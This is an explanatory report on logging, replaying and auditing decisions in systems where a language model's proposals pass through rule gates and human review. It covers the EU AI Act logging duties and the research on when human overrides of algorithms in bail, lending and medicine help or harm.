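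Even a perfect system of this kind repeats its output only if the model, software and hardware stay the same. To regenerate a March recommendation in September, the shop would need the whole March setup. Most shops rent a model on a provider's servers and can't preserve any part of that setup.

### How often the recommendation changes

Many changes in wording don't change the decision, so an auditor cares more about the *action flip rate*, the share of repeated calls that recommend a different action.

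Setting the temperature to zero makes a model change its verdict less often but doesn't eliminate the changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 13.3% of repetitions at temperature one and 2.8% at zero. For GPT-4.1-mini the figures were 13.9% and 7.9%, and on one question it still changed its verdict in 50% of repetitions at temperature zero.

Newer models also change some of their answers when a run is repeated, and similar totals can hide the changes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort the same 1,131 research records twice. It kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 were kept in only one run. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found the same pattern in voting advice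 for 6,022 people. The second run recommended the same party to 85% of them, so roughly 900 people got different advice, yet each party's share of the recommendations hardly changed.

Verdicts that change when a model is rerun may be concentrated in borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five runs of Jev, a model that attaches a probability to each verdict, on the same grading questions. On one question set, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Luna, a language model in the same study, judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71.

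Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, measured the flip rate for recommended actions directly, by asking GPT-4o ten times what a university should do about each of 800 students. The study supports little more than the claim that the rate was above zero. One table gives flip rates of 11.0%, 2.1% and 6.6% for three ways of supplying the student's data, and another gives 2.9%, 0.8% and 0.2% for the same three. The temperatures were 0.7 and 0.1, and Atkinson was testing his own rival system.

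If an auditor regenerates the output for 1,000 genuine log entries and the model's flip rate is 8%, about 80 won't match, and the auditor couldn't distinguish a forged entry from those 80. A match is also weak evidence that an entry is genuine, since a forger would naturally write down the answer the model usually gives. Running one prompt a hundred times gives an estimate of how often the model recommends a refund for such a complaint, but it can't establish what the model recommended on the evening in question.

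To check a decision later, the auditor needs the model output that the shop stored at the time. *Replay* means running the stored output and the stored facts through the gate again and comparing the result with the recorded one. The gate always gives the same result for the same inputs, so even one mismatch in 1,000 needs an explanation.

### A log entry for one refund

The broken headphones make a good test of what to store, in the version where the gate missed last week's 60 dollar credit because it was a voucher in another system. The shop's entry might look like this:

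```
entry:          5012
time:           1 Dec 2026, 21:04
inputs:         complaint no. 3391, order no. 88213
model, prompt:  exact model version, temperature 0; refund prompt 14
raw output:     refund(order_number = 88213, amount = 180)
rule version:   refund gate 3
state read:     paid 180; refunded 0; bought 19 Nov; today 1 Dec
thresholds:     total 100 dollars; age 30 days
result:         escalate (total 180 is over 100)
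reviewer:       clerk 17, 2 Dec, 09:10
override:       yes, 120 instead of 180
reason:         voucher for 60 dollars on 24 Nov, same fault
final effect:   120 dollars paid, bank reference 70418, 09:11
```

Each of the main fields answers a question that the others can't.

| Missing field | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Nobody can tell whether the model misread the complaint or the customer lied in it. |
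| Model and prompt version | If bad proposals become more common, the shop can't connect the change to a new model or prompt. |
| Raw output | The auditor has nothing to put through the gate and can only ask the model again. |
| Rule version | The auditor tests an old decision against today's rule and reports errors that never happened. |
| State read | Replay uses today's database, which now contains the 120 dollar refund, and refuses the proposal instead of escalating it. |
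| Thresholds | If somebody has since raised the limit to 200 in a settings file, replay commits the 180 dollars. |
| Result | Replay produces an answer but there is nothing to compare it with. |
| Reviewer | The shop can't check whether this person had the authority to decide, or how often she is right. |
| Override and reason | The 120 dollars look like the model's own proposal, or like an unexplained whim of the clerk's. |
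| Final effect | The log contains an approval, but the payment may have failed or gone out twice. |

The state is the field that programmers most easily forget to record, because the facts are still in the database when they write the code. The state includes the date of the decision. Without that date, a 90 dollar refund that the gate committed on day 12 would fail a replay in September, when the purchase is more than 30 days old.

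The entry also omits what the clerk saw on the screen. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a log line recording Alice's approval does not identify what she approved or which policy applied. They store a snapshot of the evidence the reviewer had, along with the version of the software that displayed it. If the clerk's screen cut off long complaints after the first few lines, only such a snapshot would show that.

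Mohsenzadegan and colleagues listed the fields needed to reconstruct a decision and measured how many of them different systems record automatically. A language model alone recorded 62.5% of the fields, most systems that also retrieved policy documents recorded about 81%, and a version with a dedicated audit component recorded all of them. The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the list themselves. The audit component raised the accuracy of decisions by only half a percentage point. When a policy changes, their design gives the rules a new version number and keeps old records under the old one, so an auditor can replay a decision under the rules that applied when it was made.

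### Append-only logs and hash chains

A log is poor evidence if somebody can quietly edit it. An *append-only* log accepts new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. If a clerk mistypes a reason, she adds a correction, and both entries stay. A database administrator can usually get around this restriction, so well-designed systems also make any change detectable.

They do so with a *hash*, a short code that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash depends on the entry's contents and on the hash of the entry before it. As a toy version, let the hash be the last three digits of

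17 × previous hash + 7 × refund in dollars,

with 000 as the starting value. Three refunds then give this chain:

| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 000 | 840 |
| 2 | 90 | 840 | 910 |
| 3 | 45 | 910 | 785 |

Suppose an employee later changes the first refund to 150 dollars. Its hash becomes 050, which no longer matches the 840 stored in the second entry. To hide the change, she has to recompute the other two hashes, and the chain then ends in 475.

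Nobody will notice unless a copy of the original 785 is kept somewhere she can't reach. The shop could email the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening. That copy would also reveal if the last entry had been deleted, because without the third refund the chain is still consistent but ends in 910 instead of 785. Entries logged since the last email are still unprotected.

The toy formula is easy to cheat, since a first refund of 1,120 dollars also gives 840. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it practically impossible to find a second input with the same hash.

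If the chain matches the accountant's copy, nobody has altered those entries since the accountant received it. But an entry may have been false from the start, for example if the clerk invented the voucher and kept the 60 dollars. The log may also be incomplete, because a refund paid by hand outside the system leaves no entry and no gap in the chain. To find such payments, an auditor has to compare the log with the bank statement line by line. Refusals don't appear on a bank statement, so to find unlogged refusals the auditor would have to start from the customers' emails.

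Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data. If the chain contains the text of a complaint, the shop can't erase it without breaking every later hash. To avoid this, the shop can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. Once the shop deletes the text, the auditor can still replay the gate, which never used the text, but can no longer check the model's output against the complaint.

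### What auditors do with the record

Replay confirms that the gate followed its rules. To find out whether the rules were any good, somebody has to look at the cases.

To check for false blocks, the auditor has an experienced clerk decide a random sample of the refused cases without seeing the gate's result, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. The share that the clerk also refuses is an estimate of gate precision. The log should also name the rule that caused each refusal, because the auditor needs a separate precision figure for each rule, as the airline's baggage gate showed.

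Cases that the gate committed by itself need their own random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of thumb that after n cases without an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, 60 cases without an error rule out an error rate above about 5%, and 300 rule out one above about 1%.

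Large refunds deserve closer attention, and an auditor can sample them more heavily as long as the estimate of the overall error rate corrects for it. Say the gate committed 9,000 refunds below 50 dollars and 1,000 above. The auditor checks 100 of each and finds 2 errors among the small ones and 10 among the large ones. Pooling the samples gives 12 errors in 200, or 6%. The correct estimate weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all refunds, which gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

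The log can also reveal *drift*, a gradual or sudden change in the cases or in the model. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* lists drift detection among the uses of logs under European law. The shop might plot the weekly share of proposals over 100 dollars, the share that the gate escalates and the share that clerks override. It would easily notice if all three jumped on the day the provider updated its model. But totals can hide changes in individual decisions. In the GPT-5.4 screening runs, the totals barely moved even though the decision changed for one record in twelve.

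Regenerating output can show whether the model's behavior has changed, though it doesn't help check a single entry. The shop can keep 200 old prompts and rerun them every week. If 5% of the recommendations normally change between runs, about 10 of the 200 will differ, and chance will seldom push that number above 16 or 17. If 40 differ after an update, the model now behaves differently, but the count doesn't show whether it is better or worse.

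Old entries also make it easy to test a new rule. Suppose the shop wants to raise its limit from 100 to 150 dollars. It runs the new gate on last year's entries and finds 240 refunds that went to a clerk but would now be paid without review. The clerks changed 12 of them and saved 40 dollars each time. At four dollars a review, the new limit would have saved 960 dollars of work and cost 480 dollars in overpayments, assuming the clerks were right and overlooked nothing.

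The log is less useful for testing a stricter rule. If the shop considers lowering the limit to 50 dollars, last year's 80 dollar refunds have no clerk's decision attached, so only the sampled ones can show what a review would have caught. A new rule may also depend on a fact the old rule didn't use, such as the age of the customer's account, so it helps to store a few more facts than the current rule needs. Replaying the log also can't predict how customers will behave once they learn that 150 dollar refunds go through.

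### Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a log that the final action depends on, then tested parts of it on 271,035 old decisions. The agent never holds the password or key for the final action. A small separate program, the commit adapter, holds it and acts only if the log already contains a valid decision. This addresses the completeness problem that hash chains leave open, because no payment can happen without an entry as long as the agent can't get the key. Many programming agents can get it, because they can use the credentials of whoever started them.

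Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

- The route that the work actually took included the approval that this route requires.
- The decision falls under the same version of the policy, and the same state of the log, that the system fixed when the case began.
- The thing about to take effect is identical, by its hash, to the thing that was approved. If the reviewer made a change, the entry holds three hashes, for the original, the change and the result. In the shop these would cover the 180 dollars, the clerk's correction and the 120 dollars.
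- If the system reuses an earlier decision, the two cases match exactly on a fixed list of facts, the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid, and the reuse has its own new entry that leads back to the original.

An entry doesn't guarantee that the payment arrives. If the bank's system fails after the shop has logged the approval, the adapter retries the payment with an identifier computed from the entry, so a bank that recognises repeated identifiers won't pay twice.

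The old decisions came from three public collections. People had accepted or rejected 33,056 code changes proposed by AI agents, edited or approved 236,532 machine-translated passages for Wikipedia, and accepted, edited or rejected 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. Bindschaedler and colleagues converted these decisions into log entries and replayed them. When they hashed the stored content of 252,386 entries again, every hash matched the recorded one.

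That result confirms only that the storage works. They distinguish four kinds of replay, from displaying the stored record to running everything again on live systems, and they evaluated the first. Displaying the record involves no new output from a model and doesn't test whether anybody could bypass the adapter.

The more informative test measured how many human reviews the system could have skipped. The system went through the decisions in order and reused an earlier one whenever the listed facts matched exactly. In a second version, fixed rules also approved short, low-risk translations that passed automatic checks and code changes that touched only documentation, without human review. Writing suggestions had no such rule. Disagreement means the system's decision differed from the one the person had made.

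| | Reviews avoided, reuse only | Reviews avoided, reuse and rules | Disagreement, all cases | Disagreement, avoided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | 0.1% | about 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | 10.6% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% | 27.6% | about 38% |

The last two columns are for reuse and rules together. The system differed from the editor on 10.6% of all translations, but on more than four in ten of those where it skipped the review. The overall rate is lower because three-quarters of the translations still went to a person, so no disagreement was possible in them. A manager who saw only the overall rate might accept it.

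Reuse worked badly for writing suggestions, probably because the list of facts was too short. It contained the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion itself, so the system could apply a verdict on one suggestion to another. The list for translations had the source passage and the languages but not the machine's draft. The list for code changes included the change itself. Reuse almost never led to a disagreement there, but it also almost never applied.

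The log made it possible to trace the trouble with translations to the rule for short passages. Adding that rule avoided another 8.2% of reviews but raised disagreement by 5.2 percentage points, so the outcome differed from the editor's decision in about 63% of the cases it exempted from review. A keyword search could classify only 14% of the disagreements. Among those, editors had smoothed clumsy sentences, moved phrases and corrected terms, none of which the automatic checks covered.

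Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because an editor who polishes an acceptable sentence counts as disagreeing and a reviewer who approved a bad code change counts as right. The study also didn't compare the design with an approval system in actual use. But it does show that an organization with decent records could have discovered that the translation rule was a bad idea before adopting it.

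### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A model that recommends refunds for headphones is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the AI Act lists minimum contents: the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not specify which data other high-risk systems must record.

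Opinions differ on how much that leaves to the company. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical log of inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from supervision that nobody really carried out. On that reading, the record should include the clerk's name and her reason as well as the model's output. Article 12 doesn't say this explicitly, but the separate duties of human oversight, covered in a later section, support that reading.

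Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, the companies that supply the system, to keep the automatic logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use it. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short in practice, because a bank's customer could dispute a loan decision a year later, after the minimum period has passed.

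None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as safety components. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

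One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, which matters a great deal when the law doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request the necessary standards "without undue delay", but sets no date for completing them. A company that designs its log before the standards are ready has to decide for itself which events are relevant, and any field it leaves out now will be missing from the entries it later has to explain.

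## Are people right when they override an algorithm?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday. It is usually right, but this week the professor broke his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the prediction, because broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula probably included none.

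Meehl nevertheless advocated formulas all his life, and he didn't want the broken leg to become a general excuse for overriding them. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula whenever they like see too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber the right ones.

How good a reason has to be depends on how good the formula is. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in a share a of cases, and a reviewer overrides it whenever she notices a certain clue. The clue turns up in a share m of the formula's mistakes and a share s of its successes. Her corrective overrides are then (1 − a) · m of all cases and her detrimental overrides are a · s, so she improves accuracy only if

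m / s > a / (1 − a).

If the formula is right 80% of the time, a clue justifies an override only if it is more than four times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its successes. If the formula is right 95% of the time, the clue has to be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily passes that test, but a defendant's sullen face probably doesn't. As the formula improves, more of a reviewer's hunches do harm, even if they are as good as before.

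Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, express the same conflict in symbols. The algorithm predicts from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history. The judge also has facts U that the data don't contain, and she is exposed to noise ε, such as her own tiredness:

algorithm's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

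The broken leg is an example of U, relevant information that the person has and the algorithm lacks. But the person deciding can mistake ε, the error in their own judgment, for U. Researchers have most closely studied which of the two has the larger effect on overrides in bail courts, where the algorithms are mostly simple scoring formulas and far less capable than language models.

### The missing outcomes in bail cases

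After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts the judge first sees a risk score, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The score often comes with a recommendation.

Outcomes exist only for the people whom judges released, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. If a judge releases a man against the algorithm's recommendation and the police arrest him again a month later, the records show a detrimental override. But if the algorithm recommends release and the judge jails him, nobody can know what he would have done if released.

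Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why a researcher can't fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. A judge may have jailed a man because he had threatened a witness, which the score didn't include, so he was more dangerous than others with his score. The assumption would make her good override look pointless.

Judges also differ in how much risk they accept. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did will override some of its detention recommendations even if she agrees with every risk score. Counting those overrides as errors would mistake a difference in preferences for a lack of skill.

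### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided both difficulties in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, judges there were to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The shift rota determined which judge a defendant got, so the assignment was close to random.

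Take a hypothetical judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, 13 of whom then committed misconduct (16.25%). At the same release rate, the algorithm would have released the 80 people with the lowest scores. If 11 of those would have committed misconduct (13.75%), the judge did 2.5 percentage points worse. In general, the effect of judge j's discretion is

Δⱼ = Mⱼ − Mₛ₍ⱼ₎,

where Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people she released and Mₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking of defendants and merely prefers another threshold gets a difference of zero, however many recommendations she overrides.

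The 11 in this example is the hard number to find, because the judge jailed some of those 80 people. The rota gave all the judges similar defendants, so if a colleague released every low-scoring defendant, her cases would show how that whole group behaves. Few judges were that lenient, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave an expected misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this step for a series of cutoffs to get a comparison for every judge.

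The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. At their own release rates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. The researchers estimate that the city could have avoided about 300 offences a year without jailing more people. The 2022 and 2023 drafts by Angelova and colleagues both report the 2.4-point increase, and the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same split of 90% and 10%.

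Some judges may worry about violence but tolerate missed court dates, and this measure would make them look worse than they are. But when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also repeated the comparison within groups of defendants by race, age, education and charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

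A less certain estimate is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, with a standard error of 14 points. In the 2022 draft, other ways of estimating the missing outcomes gave figures from 41% to 92%. The figure fell to 8% when the researchers counted only people released without money bail, although nearly all the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Many of the worst decisions may therefore have been mistakes about whether defendants could pay bail. For example, a judge might set bail at 5,000 dollars expecting the defendant to stay in jail, but the defendant is released because his brother pays the deposit.

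### A trial that favoured the judge

An earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, also found that judges rank defendants badly. In simulations, a machine-learning algorithm could have cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Even a model that the researchers trained to imitate the judges outperformed them. It copied how they usually weighed the facts, but not their inconsistency from day to day.

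By contrast, in the first randomized trial in a working court, the judge did better than the risk score would have done alone, because the score recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed the trial, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the score before deciding on cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the score made no significant difference to either kind of error across the 1,891 cases, although decisions followed the recommendation about 70% of the time when it was available.

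These results conflict less than they seem to. The trial tested the algorithm with the threshold its designers had chosen, so an overly strict threshold counted against it. Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold to match each judge, so they compared only the rankings. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make worse decisions if its threshold is badly set. The two courts also used different tools, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. But a company whose staff constantly override a system should test the threshold before blaming the staff.

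### Overrides that helped

Call workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that the authorities will remove the child from home or that somebody will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

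After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs. For example, database queries had returned zero for families that did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history could have struck them as odd.

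This is good evidence that people can notice a malfunction, but weaker evidence that their overrides are right in general. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the model should have displayed, and most of the differences were small. Angelova and colleagues object in a 2022 draft that a study of this kind can't measure how much the overrides improved or harmed the accuracy of decisions. A faulty input is also close to Meehl's broken leg, since it is a definite fact that the formula can't take into account.

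*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan officers worked with a very accurate algorithm. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that following it was usually sensible and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. The officers' disagreements were most useful when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent. A hypothetical example is a rejection whose listed reasons mostly favour the applicant.

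Officers who could see the main factors behind each recommendation didn't disagree much more often than the others, but they chose their disagreements better. They approved more qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have turned away, without a significant rise in loans that later went bad. Officers who disagreed too often made worse decisions. This fits the inequality above, because when an algorithm is very accurate, only a rare and telling clue justifies an override.

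Two other studies of finance also found some support for human judgment. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses added more profit beyond the algorithm's recommendations when they gathered and used soft information, the kind that doesn't fit on a form. They added less when they were mentally tired, distrusted algorithms or had interests that differed from the company's. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that giving a banker at a large European savings bank the final say over an AI's investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

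Shop managers often know things that ordering software doesn't. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket managers regularly moved suggested orders from busy days to quieter ones, when staff had more time to fill the shelves. The software left that work out of its calculations, so an analyst who used only the software's measure of cost would have counted sensible overrides as errors. At a retailer of car parts, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides lowered profits overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are a poor guide to demand for such products, so a person has a better chance of improving on the algorithm's recommendation.

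Hiring managers did less well in a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), which Angelova and colleagues cite. The study looked at companies that used a job test to rate applicants. Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. If they had mostly been acting on good private information, they should have ended up with better ones.

### Medication alerts

Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. The warnings usually come from fixed rules, like the shop's gate, but the doctor can dismiss them with a click. In the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues (2020), doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings.

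These rates alone don't show whether the doctors were right. In the studies where reviewers read the cases, they judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The results varied partly because the alerts differed and partly because the reviewers used different criteria. Reviewers mostly assessed whether the decision was reasonable, not whether the patient came to harm.

Nanji and colleagues (2014) separated the alerts by type in a study of outpatient care.

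| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergies | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed allergy warnings and kidney warnings equally often, but they were nearly always right about the allergies and nearly always wrong about the kidneys. Allergy lists often contain mild reactions from years ago, or a drug that the patient has since taken safely, so the doctor may well know of a good reason to ignore the warning. Poor kidney function is harder to notice without a laboratory result, which the software has.

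Useless alerts probably make doctors more likely to ignore useful ones. A doctor who has correctly dismissed nine allergy warnings in a morning may also dismiss a useful tenth warning about the patient's kidneys. An average override rate hides this approval fatigue. As with the airline's gates, only separate figures for each rule show which ones to remove.

### Following advice that is wrong

People also leave wrong recommendations in place. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

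| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would miss the benefit of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

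A real product should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but this may not make its users more careful. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of different quality for assessing job applications. The recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. This suggests that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the model improves, so a company that has measured that share should measure it again after an upgrade.

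The opposite of such automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had also seen the algorithm outperform the human. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite later work in which people knowingly accepted less accurate forecasts in return for some control over the result.

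The same person could show both tendencies, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects which one dominates. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and in aircraft cockpits, where a careful person could in principle establish the facts. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as how a student will perform or whether a defendant will return to court. No forecasting method of that kind can be right every time, so its users regularly see it fail and have a reason to distrust it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review fits this pattern. They found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in one sentencing study, the recommendations' influence declined over time.

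But recruiters also forecast what people will do, and the recruiters Dell'Acqua studied still became careless. The distinction helps a company decide which error to look for first, but the company still has to test for both.

### Recommendations and blame

A person may follow a recommendation without believing it is right. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to separate the two. Judges there already saw whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, without changing the algorithm, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

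Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones, even though the new recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. If judges had used the algorithm only to predict misconduct, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

Some of that increase occurred because the same law required judges to consider the risk level, which a few had been ignoring. Albright estimated that the levels had already influenced about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, she estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. As a further check, she looked at defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage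 points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible. A released defendant who commits a crime may end up in the newspaper, while a jailed defendant who would have stayed out of trouble goes unnoticed. This pushes a cautious judge towards money bail. Once the state recommended leniency, part of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on the legislature.

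The data can't show what the judges were thinking. A theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describes a broader mechanism in which any recommendation becomes a default that people are reluctant to depart from. Fear of blame is one reason for that reluctance, and evidence from elections suggests that it matters. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

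A low override rate can therefore mean that the system is good or that disagreeing with it is risky. The shop has the same problem on a small scale. The clerk can blame the software for any mistake if she pays the 180 dollars the model recommended, but if she pays 120, her name and reason go into the log. The shop needs a record of her reason, though having to write it down makes it easier to agree with the model.

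### What good overriders do differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm in the bail study could have been lucky. To check, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who did well compared with the algorithm in the first half tended to do so again in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

They then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group included some judges whose results were too uncertain to classify as worse than the algorithm, so it made up more than 10% of the judges. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. The stronger judges didn't override significantly less often, and they didn't differ noticeably in experience, politics or legal training. Former police officers were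 less likely to be among them.

The two groups also treated the recorded facts alike. The researchers trained one model to predict the stronger judges' decisions and another to predict the weaker judges', using only the information the algorithm had. Following either model would have produced nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups must come largely from how they used information the algorithm lacked.

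Much of that information was in the written reports, so both groups had it. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, though neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating factors such as a threat to a witness, though both do predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The stronger judges also set money bail less often and ordered measures such as drug treatment or supervision more often.

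A judge has little chance to learn which of these facts matter, because she sees only what released defendants do. She never finds out that she jailed somebody unnecessarily, which may be why years on the bench made no clear difference. Laboratory studies suggest that feedback would help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial algorithm. The participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and people did considerably worse in later experiments without this feedback. Nobody has tested such feedback on the judges in the bail study, and the court couldn't provide it for jailed defendants.

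The stronger and weaker judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, a rape or another serious violent crime while on release. The judge hearing such a case is usually not the one who released the defendant, and the case gives her almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. The weaker judges had mostly returned to normal by the fourth shift. In the meantime, they jailed more people whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among those they released did not detectably drop.

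## How do people respond when the advice comes from a language model?

The judges and loan officers in the older studies mostly saw a score or a category. A language model gives advice in sentences, often several suggestions with reasons, so the reader can accept one, ignore another and misunderstand a third. Most of the experiments on how people handle such advice come from medicine, including a large one at clinics in Kenya in 2025.

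### A trial in Kenyan clinics

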